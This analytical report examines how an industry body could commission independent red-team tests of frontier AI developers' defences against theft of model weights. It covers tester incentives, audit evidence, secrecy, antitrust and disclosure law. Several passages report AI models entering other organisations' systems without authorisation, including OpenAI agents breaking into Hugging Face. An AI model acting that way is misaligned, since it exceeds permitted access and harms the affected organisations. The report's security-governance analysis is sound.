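In finance, the tested company chooses a red team from a limited set of firms and pays its bill, so the testers depend on the company whose failings they are supposed to report. A public authority oversees this arrangement. Without that oversight, an industry body would need another way to keep testers honest. Finding testers would also be hard, because few firms are skilled enough to imitate a state attacker.

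### The payment conflict

A red team that depends on a company for income has a reason to write a mild report, and the prospect of other work from that company may be a stronger temptation than the fee for the test. Suppose a security firm makes a profit of $400,000 from testing a frontier developer, and another $1 million a year from other work for the same client, such as routine penetration tests. If a harsh report made the client 30 percentage points more likely to take that other work elsewhere for the next three years, the firm would lose $900,000 in expected profit, more than twice what it earned from the test.

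The firm could make the developer look more secure without lying. It could spend the last month on an unpromising route, accept a scope that leaves out contractors, or call a route to the weights "theoretical" because it began with a leg-up. It might not notice its own bias. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. It also describes a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

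A developer that hires a red team has mixed motives. A factory that hires a pollution auditor may want only a clean report, but the developer also wants to know whether a foreign state could steal its most valuable asset, so it has some reason to pay for an honest answer. That reason is strongest while the report stays inside the company. Once an organiser can use the report to order an eight-week delay, managers have much more to gain from mild findings. An industry body that gains more power over repairs will therefore also increase the pressure on testers to soften their reports.

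### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to relieve this pressure comes from factories in Gujarat, India. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its air and water, and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator.

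The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and fresh certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. Even so, plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Reports sold for about $480 on average, and for as little as $200, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about $800. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

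Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old rules. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, $900 in the first year, which covered a proper audit and a modest profit.
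- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to re-measure a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants were within the legal limit for suspended particles, a dangerous air pollutant, but 59 percent exceeded it in the re-checks. Auditors had reported 73 percent of their readings as just below the limit (between 75 and 100 percent of it), compared with only 19 percent of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant as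 compliant.

The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported higher pollution under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from selecting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors placed 39 percent of particle readings just below the limit, where 14 percent of the re-checks fell.

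The factories also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants under the old rules. Most of the reduction came from the plants that had polluted most. Honest reports mattered to the factories because the regulator could act on them. It kept its harshest penalties for large violations, and in the year before the study it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants.

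The researchers introduced the changes together, so they cannot tell how much each contributed, though they found some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor can take a higher fee and still accept a bribe. If auditors are re-checked but not randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency still attracts clients. An organiser that copied only the central pool might get much less than an 80 percent improvement.

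### What carries over to covert tests

Random assignment and central payment could be applied to threat-led tests fairly easily, but re-checks would be harder. A factory's emissions vary, but a second reading at the same chimney soon afterwards is still a fair check on the first. A second red team, however, would arrive just after the company's defenders had replayed the first attack and started repairs. Even on an unchanged network, two honest teams could try different routes and only one might succeed, so a difference between their reports would be weak evidence that either had been dishonest.

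There would also be too few tests to base testers' pay on accuracy. With two tests a year, an organiser that repeated a fifth of them would repeat one every two and a half years. In Gujarat, auditors' pay for accuracy was based on readings of up to nine pollutants from each plant, and auditors filed more than 150 reports a year under the new rules.

An organiser could instead check parts of the work. Red teams can keep a detailed log of their actions, which a second firm could compare with the report. This would catch testers who had reached the weight storage and then played down the route, but not testers who had stopped trying.

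Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by the economist Rahman that could help with this. An inspector's employer secretly changes something at random, then checks whether the inspector reports it. The organiser of a red-team test could plant three harmless weaknesses, such as a forgotten account that opens an empty server. A competent team that searched properly should find at least one.

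Someone at the company would have to help plant these weaknesses and could warn the testers. A real intruder might find them first, so none could give access to anything valuable. Good testers might also recognise a planted weakness because it looked too convenient. Planting weaknesses would therefore be a reasonable way to check testers' effort, but a poor way to measure whether they could match a state-level attacker.

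### How CREST approves testers

Accreditation checks testers' competence more directly than their honesty. CREST, the British non-profit that accredits testers for the Bank of England's CBEST scheme, examines firms' capabilities, policies and procedures, and sets exams for individuals. It also helped develop the higher standards for CBEST testers, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *Bank of England works with CREST to deliver cyber security framework*. With CBEST, CREST also began to require accreditation of commercial intelligence providers.

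The exams are better at setting a minimum standard than at identifying the best attackers. Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data* explains that one of them, the CRT, covers basic assessments and known bugs in common applications, networks and databases. CREST has harder exams, but examiners cannot easily set questions on flaws they do not know about, and a state-level attacker may use unpublished flaws in unusual systems, such as the software that runs a training cluster.

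In August 2020, files bearing the name of NCC Group, a large testing firm and CREST member, appeared on GitHub and Dropbox. They included notes and training material for CREST exams. Computing quoted one file that offered a "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time".

CREST's chair, Mark Turner, was a director at NCC Group and withdrew from the inquiry. CREST appointed a former police officer to investigate, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre assisted. Before that appointment, some people in the industry had little confidence in the inquiry because of NCC's close links to CREST, according to The Register's *CREST exam cheat-sheet scandal* (2020).

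The inquiry took a year. *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* (Muncaster, 2021) reports that 25 of about 400 files contained material of concern. CREST concluded that on two occasions between 2012 and 2014, some NCC employees and candidates had broken its code of conduct and their confidentiality agreements. It held NCC "vicariously responsible" as their employer, but found no sign that candidates had gained an advantage. Muncaster says NCC employees posted the files, whereas PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* (2021) reports that nobody established who posted them.

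NCC Group (2021) accepted CREST's requirements and stressed that the inquiry had found no evidence that the company knew of the breaches or condoned them. In The Register's *CREST president Ian Glover to retire after 13 years* (2021), however, former employees described a culture of sharing exam material with candidates. CREST declined to publish the investigator's full report because it had promised contributors confidentiality, according to The Register's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021). Outsiders therefore had little means of deciding between the two accounts.

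CREST judged that the breaches did not meet its threshold for expelling a member. It imposed new security and procedural requirements on NCC, updated the exams, and promised clearer guidance on training. It also decided that member firms seeking accreditation would have to make declarations about their training material.

This exposes a conflict of interest in accreditation itself, though it is not evidence that a bank received a poor test. Testing firms pay the body that approves them and elect the executive that runs it. CREST charges every member the same fee, which limits the influence of the largest ones. However, the panel that made the recommendations on NCC consisted of its industry peers on that executive. Brian Honan, the founder of a security consultancy, told Muncaster that the industry lacked ways to hold individuals, companies and certification bodies to account. In CBEST, the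 Bank of England could presumably replace CREST if the Bank lost confidence in it. In an AI scheme without a public authority, one members' body would rely on another to accredit the testers.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

AI developers have promised to bring in outside auditors, though mainly to examine how the developers control their models. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a two-page document also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, were not among the six companies.

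Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the commitment's four layers of controls and audits. Companies must first monitor what their models can do and whether those models behave as intended. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. Each company must also "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees fixes.

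The audit clause refers to the controls in the first layer, which concern models. These include cybersecurity, but the aim is to stop models from helping attackers or breaking into systems themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar testing incidents. The four layers do not mention hackers who break into a developer to steal a model.

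A developer could count the protection of its weights among the controls and invite a red team to test it, but nothing obliges it to do so. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Basu (2026) summarised the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards, and the text allows that the measures may later become law.

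A New York Times report cited by Duball, published on the day of the signing, gave new evidence that internal checks are not enough. According to the report, OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into a platform for sharing models. An employee who raises such a concern depends on the company even more than a hired tester does.

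### What counts as independent

In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objected in November that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of this kind and would probably gain from stricter qualifications. The objection is still correct, because the audit clause requires independence without defining it.

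Desai argues that firms assessing controls they helped design should face scrutiny, and that customers may mistake a favourable but narrow report for a general endorsement. Both points apply to company tests. For example, a red team whose parent company had sold the developer its monitoring software would have a reason not to show how easily an intruder could avoid it. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, explain their methods and undergo independent quality reviews.

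The qualifications Desai discusses fit red teams less well. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand models and attacks on them, from assurance professionals, who examine governance and internal controls. Desai praises a joint service from the accountants' body AICPA and the certification company AIUC that combines technical tests of AI agents with SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls. Someone could excel at either the tests or the examination without ever having broken into a live network undetected.

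A stricter definition of independence appeared in September, after several AI company leaders called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control. The signatories want evaluators that frontier developers do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with developers, and that accept no payment or other reward that depends on their findings. They also want developers to use several evaluation organisations and let them share where their conclusions differ. The proposed evaluations would cover companies' operations and safeguards as well as their models, so they could include how companies protect model weights.

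In the earlier example, the ban on other business would remove the $1 million a year that tempted the testers. But a developer could still choose and pay its evaluators under these conditions. A repeat contract may be a reward that depends on findings, and a company that drops a harsh evaluator can give another reason for doing so. The signatories also want evaluators to be open about their findings. This suits tests of a model better than tests of its developer's security, because publishing security findings could help thieves.

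In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum published *Third-Party Assessments*, a technical report in a series on the frameworks that developers use to manage the risks of their models. The Forum has published nothing equivalent on who should attack a member's networks to test them, or what independence that tester should have. SAFA, the planned standards authority, could fill this gap if its certification of auditors also covered red teams.

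### How scarce suitable testers are

Every independence rule further reduces the already small number of firms an organiser can use. The security company Prism Infosec became one of only 16 firms worldwide with CBEST accreditation, according to RegTech Analyst's *Prism Infosec joins elite CBEST group to secure UK banks*.

As a rough estimate, suppose each of the 16 firms employs 12 experienced attackers, or 192 in all. Perhaps a quarter of them could build new tools and stay hidden from good defenders for months, and perhaps a third of those know large computing clusters well enough to attack one. That leaves 16 people, enough for about three teams. These fractions are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. If both were a half, 48 people would remain, enough for eight or nine teams, and if both were a tenth, only about two would remain.

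The starting figure of 16 firms is also uncertain, because some may provide only threat intelligence. Many American security contractors have no reason to seek British accreditation, although their staff may include former government hackers with the most relevant experience. Those people would bring their skills to a red team, but not their old employer's secret tools or current intelligence. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence and cybersecurity expertise among the federal capabilities that no private company can replicate.

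Formal qualifications are of limited help in finding suitable testers. A team could meet the EU's minimum experience requirements and still be far less capable than the dedicated state units at the top of RAND's scale.

Demand would be small, at about two tests a year for the Forum's six members. Three teams could handle that if banks did not need them at the same time. But each team would then attack a frontier developer only once every 18 months, which is too rarely to support a specialist business. The teams would look for other work between tests, and the developers would be the customers most interested in their knowledge of AI clusters. A strict ban on other business could therefore drive away the best candidates unless the organiser paid them a retainer.

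With so few teams, random assignment might be predictable. If one team had a conflict of interest and another was busy testing a bank, the developer would know in advance who was coming. It might even create the conflict by hiring the team it feared most for an unrelated job.

AI could relieve part of the shortage. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI suggest that models can already do some of the technical work of breaking into systems. A small team could let models search code and try many possible routes into a system, while people planned the attack, deceived employees and entered buildings. But frontier developers control the strongest models. If a red team used a model from one of the tested company's competitors through its ordinary interface, it would send details of the company's weaknesses to the competitor's computers. The team could avoid this by running a weaker model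 on its own machines.

### Four payment rules in the invented case

In the invented case, the managers want to avoid the eight-week delay, which would cost $400 million, and want the report to call the danger theoretical. How hard they can press the testers for that wording depends on who chose the testers and who pays them.

| Payment rule | Who chooses | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
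| Company's choice | Developer, from an accredited list | Developer | Testers want repeat work |
| Assigned testers | Organiser, at random | Developer | Developer can withhold money or offer other work |
| Central pool | Organiser, at random | All members, at a flat rate | No reward for effort |
| Pool with accuracy pay | Organiser, at random | All members, partly as a bonus | Accuracy is hard to measure |

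If the developer chooses the testers, it will probably hire a firm it already knows. Such a firm can start quickly and is less likely to damage the cluster, but it may also want to keep the developer's business. For example, a manager who reads the draft report might ask whether "critical" is a fair rating for an attack that began with a leg-up. The testers know that their contract for routine penetration tests is soon due for renewal, so they might change the rating to "moderate" and move the route from the first page to an appendix. They could do this without writing anything false. In finance, the authority's test manager would have followed the attack and might object to the changes. An industry organiser could copy that safeguard by sending someone to the weekly meetings.

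When the organiser assigns the testers, the developer cannot choose a lenient firm, and a firm cannot improve its chance of being assigned again by writing a mild report. The developer's managers can still put pressure on the testers by disputing the invoice until the testers soften the report, or by mentioning a large contract that will soon be open to bids. The organiser could remove most of this pressure by requiring the developer to deposit the fee before the attack and barring the testers from working for the developer for three years afterwards. But these rules would make the assignment less attractive to testing firms, which are scarce.

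If a central pool paid the testers, the managers could not withhold payment. At $3 million per test, two tests a year would cost the six members $1 million each. The $6 million total would be twice the Forum's 2025 revenue, but very little compared with a $400 million delay. The testers would report the route frankly if they found it. However, they would receive the same fee if they gave up in the sixth week, when they first reached a system that the contractor's account could not open, and nobody would learn that a route existed.

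The members also control the pool, so if none of them wants expensive findings, they can agree on a fee too low to cover twelve weeks of skilled work. The ordinary audit market in Gujarat had the same problem, with prices below the cost of taking the measurements. An organiser could guard against this by letting independent directors set the fee.

A bonus for accuracy gives the testers a reason to keep testing. The organiser could hold back $600,000 of the $3 million until a second firm had compared the red team's log with its report and the organiser had counted how many planted weaknesses the team found. The testers would then risk the bonus if they called the route to the storage "moderate" or stopped early. They might respond by hunting for planted weaknesses instead of behaving like a patient intruder, so the bonus should depend mostly on the comparison with the log.

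A simple bonus for reaching the weights would be worse, because the testers would ask for generous leg-ups and have a reason to exaggerate what they had achieved, and the managers could fairly say so. It would also break the AI Evaluator Forum's condition against rewards that depend on findings. A bonus for an accurate report avoids this problem because the testers can earn it whether or not they reach the storage.

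For a scheme with six members, the most practical choice is probably to fund the tests from a central pool, have the organiser assign the testers, and have a second firm read the logs. The organiser could delay planting weaknesses until it had enough experience to do so safely. It would need at least three qualified teams to choose from, and would have to spend part of the pool on keeping them available between tests.

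## Keeping findings secret and staying within the law

A frank test report could save a state-level attacker months of work, so the organiser has to decide where to keep it. American law also limits what rival developers can tell one another about the findings, and a court may order a company to hand over its report.

### Where to keep a report

The developer has a copy of the findings, the red team has the logs from which it wrote the report, and a second firm that checks those logs will hold the most detailed record. Contracts can require both firms to work on the developer's machines and delete their own records at the end. The organiser then has three main ways to learn the results.

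| Arrangement | Organiser learns | Rivals learn | Government learns | Public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full report stays with the developer, supervised reading | Everything, but only during visits | Nothing, unless the organiser issues a warning | What the developer agrees to show, or what the law requires | That a test took place |
| Graded summary | A grade and the type of weakness | The grade, if members agree | The grade | The grade, if published |
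| Central store | Everything, for every member | Lessons from several reports | Potentially everything, by request or court order | Statistics covering several companies |

The nuclear industry already uses a form of supervised reading, in which government inspectors read the industry institute's reports at the plants. For an AI developer, two of the organiser's staff could read the report on a computer with no network connection and take notes only on agreed points. So that the developer cannot rewrite awkward passages before they arrive without being noticed, the red team can give the organiser a digital fingerprint of the finished report, a short string of characters calculated from the text. Changing a single word would produce a different string, but nobody could work out the text from the string. The main drawback of supervised reading is that the organiser cannot easily compare reports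 kept in six buildings, so it may not notice that the same tool failed at three companies.

A graded summary is easier to guard, but readers can't tell from a grade of 4 what went wrong or whether the grade was fair. A leaked list of grades could still help an attacker by showing which developer has the worst defences.

Keeping all the reports in a central store is the best arrangement for spotting shared weaknesses, but also the most attractive to thieves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each company and the organiser has a 3 percent chance a year of losing whatever reports it holds. The expected loss from six reports is 0.18 a year whether six companies hold one each or the organiser holds them all. But an attacker could obtain all six from the organiser in one operation, and would be willing to spend far more on it. Central storage therefore makes sense only if the organiser is much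 harder to break into than its members. A body with the Frontier Model Forum's revenue of $3 million could hardly achieve that against a capable state.

Writing about model tests, Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with access to every developer's unreleased models would become "one of the world's highest-value espionage targets". An organiser of company tests needs no access to the models, but its files could show a thief how to reach them. Nguyen and colleagues recommend separating unclassified ratings, findings confidential to the developer and classified details from the start, because secrecy designations tend to expand when nobody has defined them. In a company test, the classified part might include the intelligence behind a scenario. If it grew to include the weakness the test found, the engineers who had to repair the network might not be allowed to read about it.

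For a body with six members, the safest arrangement is probably for the developer to keep the full report and for the organiser to receive a fingerprint of it and a short summary in a standard format. The organiser could use the summaries to spot some common weaknesses. Once a second test had confirmed a repair, the developer could delete the details most useful to an attacker.

### What outsiders can check

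Secrecy protects the weights but makes the scheme hard to trust. If an organiser announces only that it has completed six tests, outsiders cannot tell whether a red team that failed to reach the weights was stopped by good defences or by overly restrictive rules. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the public would trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear. They also expect allied governments to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as a judge of standards.

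Combining results gives little protection when there are so few companies. If the organiser reports that testers reached the weights in one of the year's two tests, anyone who knows which two companies were tested has an even chance of guessing which one had the weaker security. The organiser could wait for the three-year cycle to end and report on all six companies together, but by then some of the results would be nearly three years old.

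The organiser could publish facts about the procedure much sooner, such as how long the attacks lasted, whether they included contractors and suppliers, how many leg-ups the red teams received and how many repairs were overdue. These facts would help outsiders judge whether the tests were serious. An independent reviewer with access to the full reports could confirm the figures, although the public would then have to trust the reviewer.

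### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts usually treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead thinks most joint safety work, including tests of one another's models, would probably be lawful under this rule. A well-designed scheme for testing companies' defences should also have a good chance of being lawful.

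In 2014, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce competition law, concluded in their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The information is usually technical. The address of an attacking server, for example, reveals nothing about a company's prices or plans.

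The statement relied partly on a letter that the Justice Department sent in 2000 to the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit serving the energy industry. The institute wanted energy companies to exchange good practices and information about vulnerabilities, which are closer than an attacker's address to what a test report contains. The department had no objection as long as participants did not discuss prices, purchasing or future products. In a 1998 letter about the Year 2000 computer bug, it had also warned companies against agreeing to avoid particular suppliers. Developers could therefore tell one another that a red team had got in through a certain product, but each should decide separately whether to stop buying it.

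These documents cover the exchange of information, but not an industry body that attacks its members, grades them and asks for repairs. The 2014 statement also drew its method from general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the agencies withdrew in December 2024. The agencies began an inquiry into possible replacements in February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a think tank, asked them to include explicit protection for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

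Officials have since sounded more cautious about AI than the 2014 statement did about cybersecurity in general. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, wanted the United States to be an AI "giant" but did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration".

An organiser can describe its plan to the Justice Department without waiting for new guidelines and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also guarantees rule-of-reason treatment for contracts for certain joint research and testing, and for standards organisations when they develop standards. Parties that notify the agencies can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of three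 times that amount. Felstead thinks the act would probably cover jointly designed protocols for testing models. It is less certain whether the act would cover a live attack on a member's network.

A favourable letter would not stop private companies or customers from suing. Even so, Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate about exemptions suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

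### Agreements on pace and price

That debate began because AI companies wanted permission to slow development together. They approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The phrase "moat-digging" suggests that the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also doubted the companies' sincerity. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

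In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating a slowdown in AI development, which may have harmed paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are also planning SAFA, the standards authority.

Security tests can raise the same problem because repairs take time. Felstead considers a scheme in which a shared auditor tests every developer's models, and all the developers pause if one model fails. A court might see this as a joint limit on output, because one company's failure would hold back the others' products. An organiser of company tests would create a similar arrangement if it asked five developers to wait while the sixth repaired its network. This would remove the competitive penalty for a slow repair but expose all six to a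 serious legal challenge.

Agreeing on prices carries a similar risk. Members could share the cost of a testing pool, but they should not agree to add a common security charge to their customers' bills. Felstead gives the example of developers promising not to undercut one another so that each can afford safety research. Courts could treat that as price-fixing despite the good motive.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published competition experts' views on agreements to slow or coordinate the release of AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption, although many wanted guidance from the agencies. One contributor cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe work, and the Court rejected that defence. The contributor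 doubted that agencies or courts could accept greater safety as a justification for reduced competition.

### How a grade could shut out a smaller rival

A test grade could harm competition even without an agreement on price or pace. Suppose the organiser can run two tests a year and its six members have filled the schedule for the next three years. A seventh developer that applies would have to wait three years for a test. If a large bank then decided to buy AI services only from companies with a grade of 1 or 2, the newcomer could not compete for the contract until its test was finished, however good its defences were. This would be a concrete example to support Cohere's complaint about a "cartel".

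The legal danger would be greater if members jointly used the grade against the newcomer. For example, members that rent out computing power could agree to refuse any developer without a good grade. A single cloud company might have sound reasons for such a policy, but a joint refusal would look like a boycott. Another contributor to the Chamber's survey warned of a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

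The organiser can reduce the danger by reserving places for non-members and letting them take the test on the same terms as members. It should publish its criteria, keep competitors' staff out of decisions about grades and allow appeals to someone outside the industry. Keeping the grades secret would be safer still and would also deny attackers a list of weak targets, but customers would then have no way to reward the developers with the best security.

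### The 2015 sharing act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies more firmly than an agency's statement can. It allows them to exchange "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" for cybersecurity purposes, and exempts the exchange from competition law. The exemption also covers help with preventing, investigating or mitigating a threat. Under the U.S. Code, recipients must respect lawful restrictions the sender places on the information, so a developer could share a finding on the condition that rivals use it only to check their own systems.

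Whether a test report qualifies depends on which part of it a company wants to share:

- **The route to the weights** probably qualifies. The definition of an indicator in the U.S. Code (2017) includes a security vulnerability, and it does not require that a real attacker has used it. The U.S. Code also lists methods of defeating a security control.
- **The recommended repair** probably counts as a defensive measure, which the U.S. Code (2024) defines as something that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability.
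- **Findings about staff** are a mixed case. The definition covers tricks that make an employee help an attacker "unwittingly", such as a false login page. It fits less well with an employee who might knowingly accept a bribe.
- **The grade and the repair timetable** probably fall outside the act. A grade describes a company more than a vulnerability, and a timetable may reveal when the company will train its next model.

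The U.S. Code rules out using the act to justify boycotts or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans. A company that wanted the act's protection would therefore have to remove such business information from the report before sharing it. It would also have to remove personal information that had no direct bearing on the threat, such as the name of an employee whose account the red team had used.

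State and local authorities generally cannot use an indicator shared with the government to take action against a company's lawful activity, though the U.S. Code allows the information to inform new cybersecurity rules. The act also protects companies from lawsuits over certain kinds of monitoring and sharing. It doesn't authorise anyone to break into a network, so the red team's permission has to come from contracts.

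The protection may soon end. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the act's original ten-year term ended in 2025 and that Congress has since alternated between short renewals and lapses. A law Congress approved on 2 September set the current expiry date of 11 December 2026, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026). The 100 days between those dates would be just long enough for the covert attack in a single test.

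In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to renew the act for ten years. The House of Representatives included the renewal in its annual defence bill, but the Senate did not. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The dispute has little to do with companies exchanging technical information.

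A lapse in the act would not make sharing illegal, but companies would again rely on the rule of reason and the agencies' 2014 statement, which would give cautious lawyers less basis for approving an exchange. A full test can take nine to twelve months, so an organiser needs contracts that would still work if the act expired partway through.

### Test reports in court

A report that the developer never shares may still reach outsiders through a lawsuit. In 2019 an intruder copied the personal data of about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One. The bank's outside lawyers arranged for the security company Mandiant to investigate. When customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report, the bank argued that the report was legally protected because it had been prepared for litigation.

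In May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report on a break-in at the bank, and a district judge upheld the order the following month. Capital One had a contract with Mandiant for similar work before the break-in, and the magistrate judge concluded that the bank would have obtained much the same report even if nobody had sued. The bank had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants, which suggested that it served ordinary business purposes.

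The ruling concerned an investigation of a real theft. A routine test report would be even harder to protect, because there is usually no theft to sue over when the test begins, and the purpose is to improve security. A rule requiring every member to undergo a test every three years would be good evidence that the company would have commissioned the report regardless of any lawsuit. Giving the report to an organiser would also weaken any claim that it was confidential legal advice. Under the 2015 act, sharing indicators with the federal government does not waive such protections, but the act has no equivalent rule for sharing with a private body. On this point, giving a finding to an agency would be less risky for a developer than giving it to an industry organiser.

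Managers might respond by asking the testers for a spoken briefing, or by removing the root causes from the written report. The root causes would be the most damaging part in court, but the organiser needs them to judge a repair. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it can't solve the problem by deleting old reports, because it has to preserve relevant evidence.

A candid report can harm the company, but if the company repaired the weakness promptly, the report could also help to show that it behaved responsibly. Judges can restrict sensitive evidence to lawyers and expert witnesses, although each law firm that receives a copy is another place hackers could steal it from. An organiser's best option is to require a complete written technical report and let the company's lawyers put their advice in a separate document. The advice would then be more likely to stay confidential, and the testers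 would not have to soften the facts.

### Permission from cloud companies

Capital One stored the stolen data with Amazon's cloud business. The intruder, a former Amazon employee, got in through a firewall that the bank had configured badly. A customer can usually authorise a test for this kind of mistake, because large cloud companies let customers attack their own accounts within published limits.

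Those limits exclude much of what a state-level attacker would try. A developer cannot authorise an attack on the software that separates one customer from another, the tools the cloud company's staff use to manage its machines, or the data centre itself. A red team that broke into these without the cloud company's consent could be committing a crime and might disrupt other customers. For a full test, the cloud company has to agree in writing and should supply a member of the control team. Otherwise its defenders might cut off the red team or report the test to the police as a real intrusion.

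An AI developer's cloud provider may also be its competitor. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out computing power and develop AI models, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have relied on such companies for computing. A competitor would therefore learn when a developer was being tested, and could block part of the test by refusing consent.

The EU's rules for banks offer a partial solution. If including a supplier in an ordinary test might harm its other customers, the supplier can hire an outside tester for a pooled test, which covers several banks and is directed by one of them. The organiser of tests for AI developers could arrange a similar test of each large cloud company and give a summary to every developer that uses the company. Members that sell computing power could promise when they join that they will consent to these tests, before they know which competitor will be tested first.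 The detailed findings would have to stay with the cloud company, because they would show how to reach several developers' weights at once.

### Sharing and withholding the findings in the invented case

In the invented case, the red team's report describes the route from a contractor's account through the scheduling tool to the weights. It also records the size of the computing cluster, the planned start of the next training run and the eight-week delay that the repair would cause. The developer keeps the report on a computer with no network connection. The organiser receives the fingerprint and a one-page summary, and two of its staff visit the developer to read the rest.

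The other five developers use similar scheduling tools. The organiser sends them a warning that describes the excessive permissions and how to restrict them. The 2015 act would probably cover sharing this warning if it were still in force. The warning omits the names of the developer and the contractor, the number of chips and the training date. Each recipient can ask the tool's supplier for a safer version, but the five should not jointly threaten to stop buying the tool.

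The eight-week delay is the most commercially sensitive fact in the report, because a competitor that knew of it could adjust its release date. Only the organiser's permanent staff and independent directors should see the timetable, and the chief executives should not discuss it when they meet. The organiser can ask the developer to close the route by a certain date and let the developer decide whether training has to wait. It can't safely ask the other five developers to delay their training as well.

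The engineer on loan from a competitor, who knows how to shorten the delay to three weeks, could still help, because the act's exemption covers assistance with mitigating a threat. The developer could discuss the order of the technical steps with the engineer without revealing when the training run was due to start.

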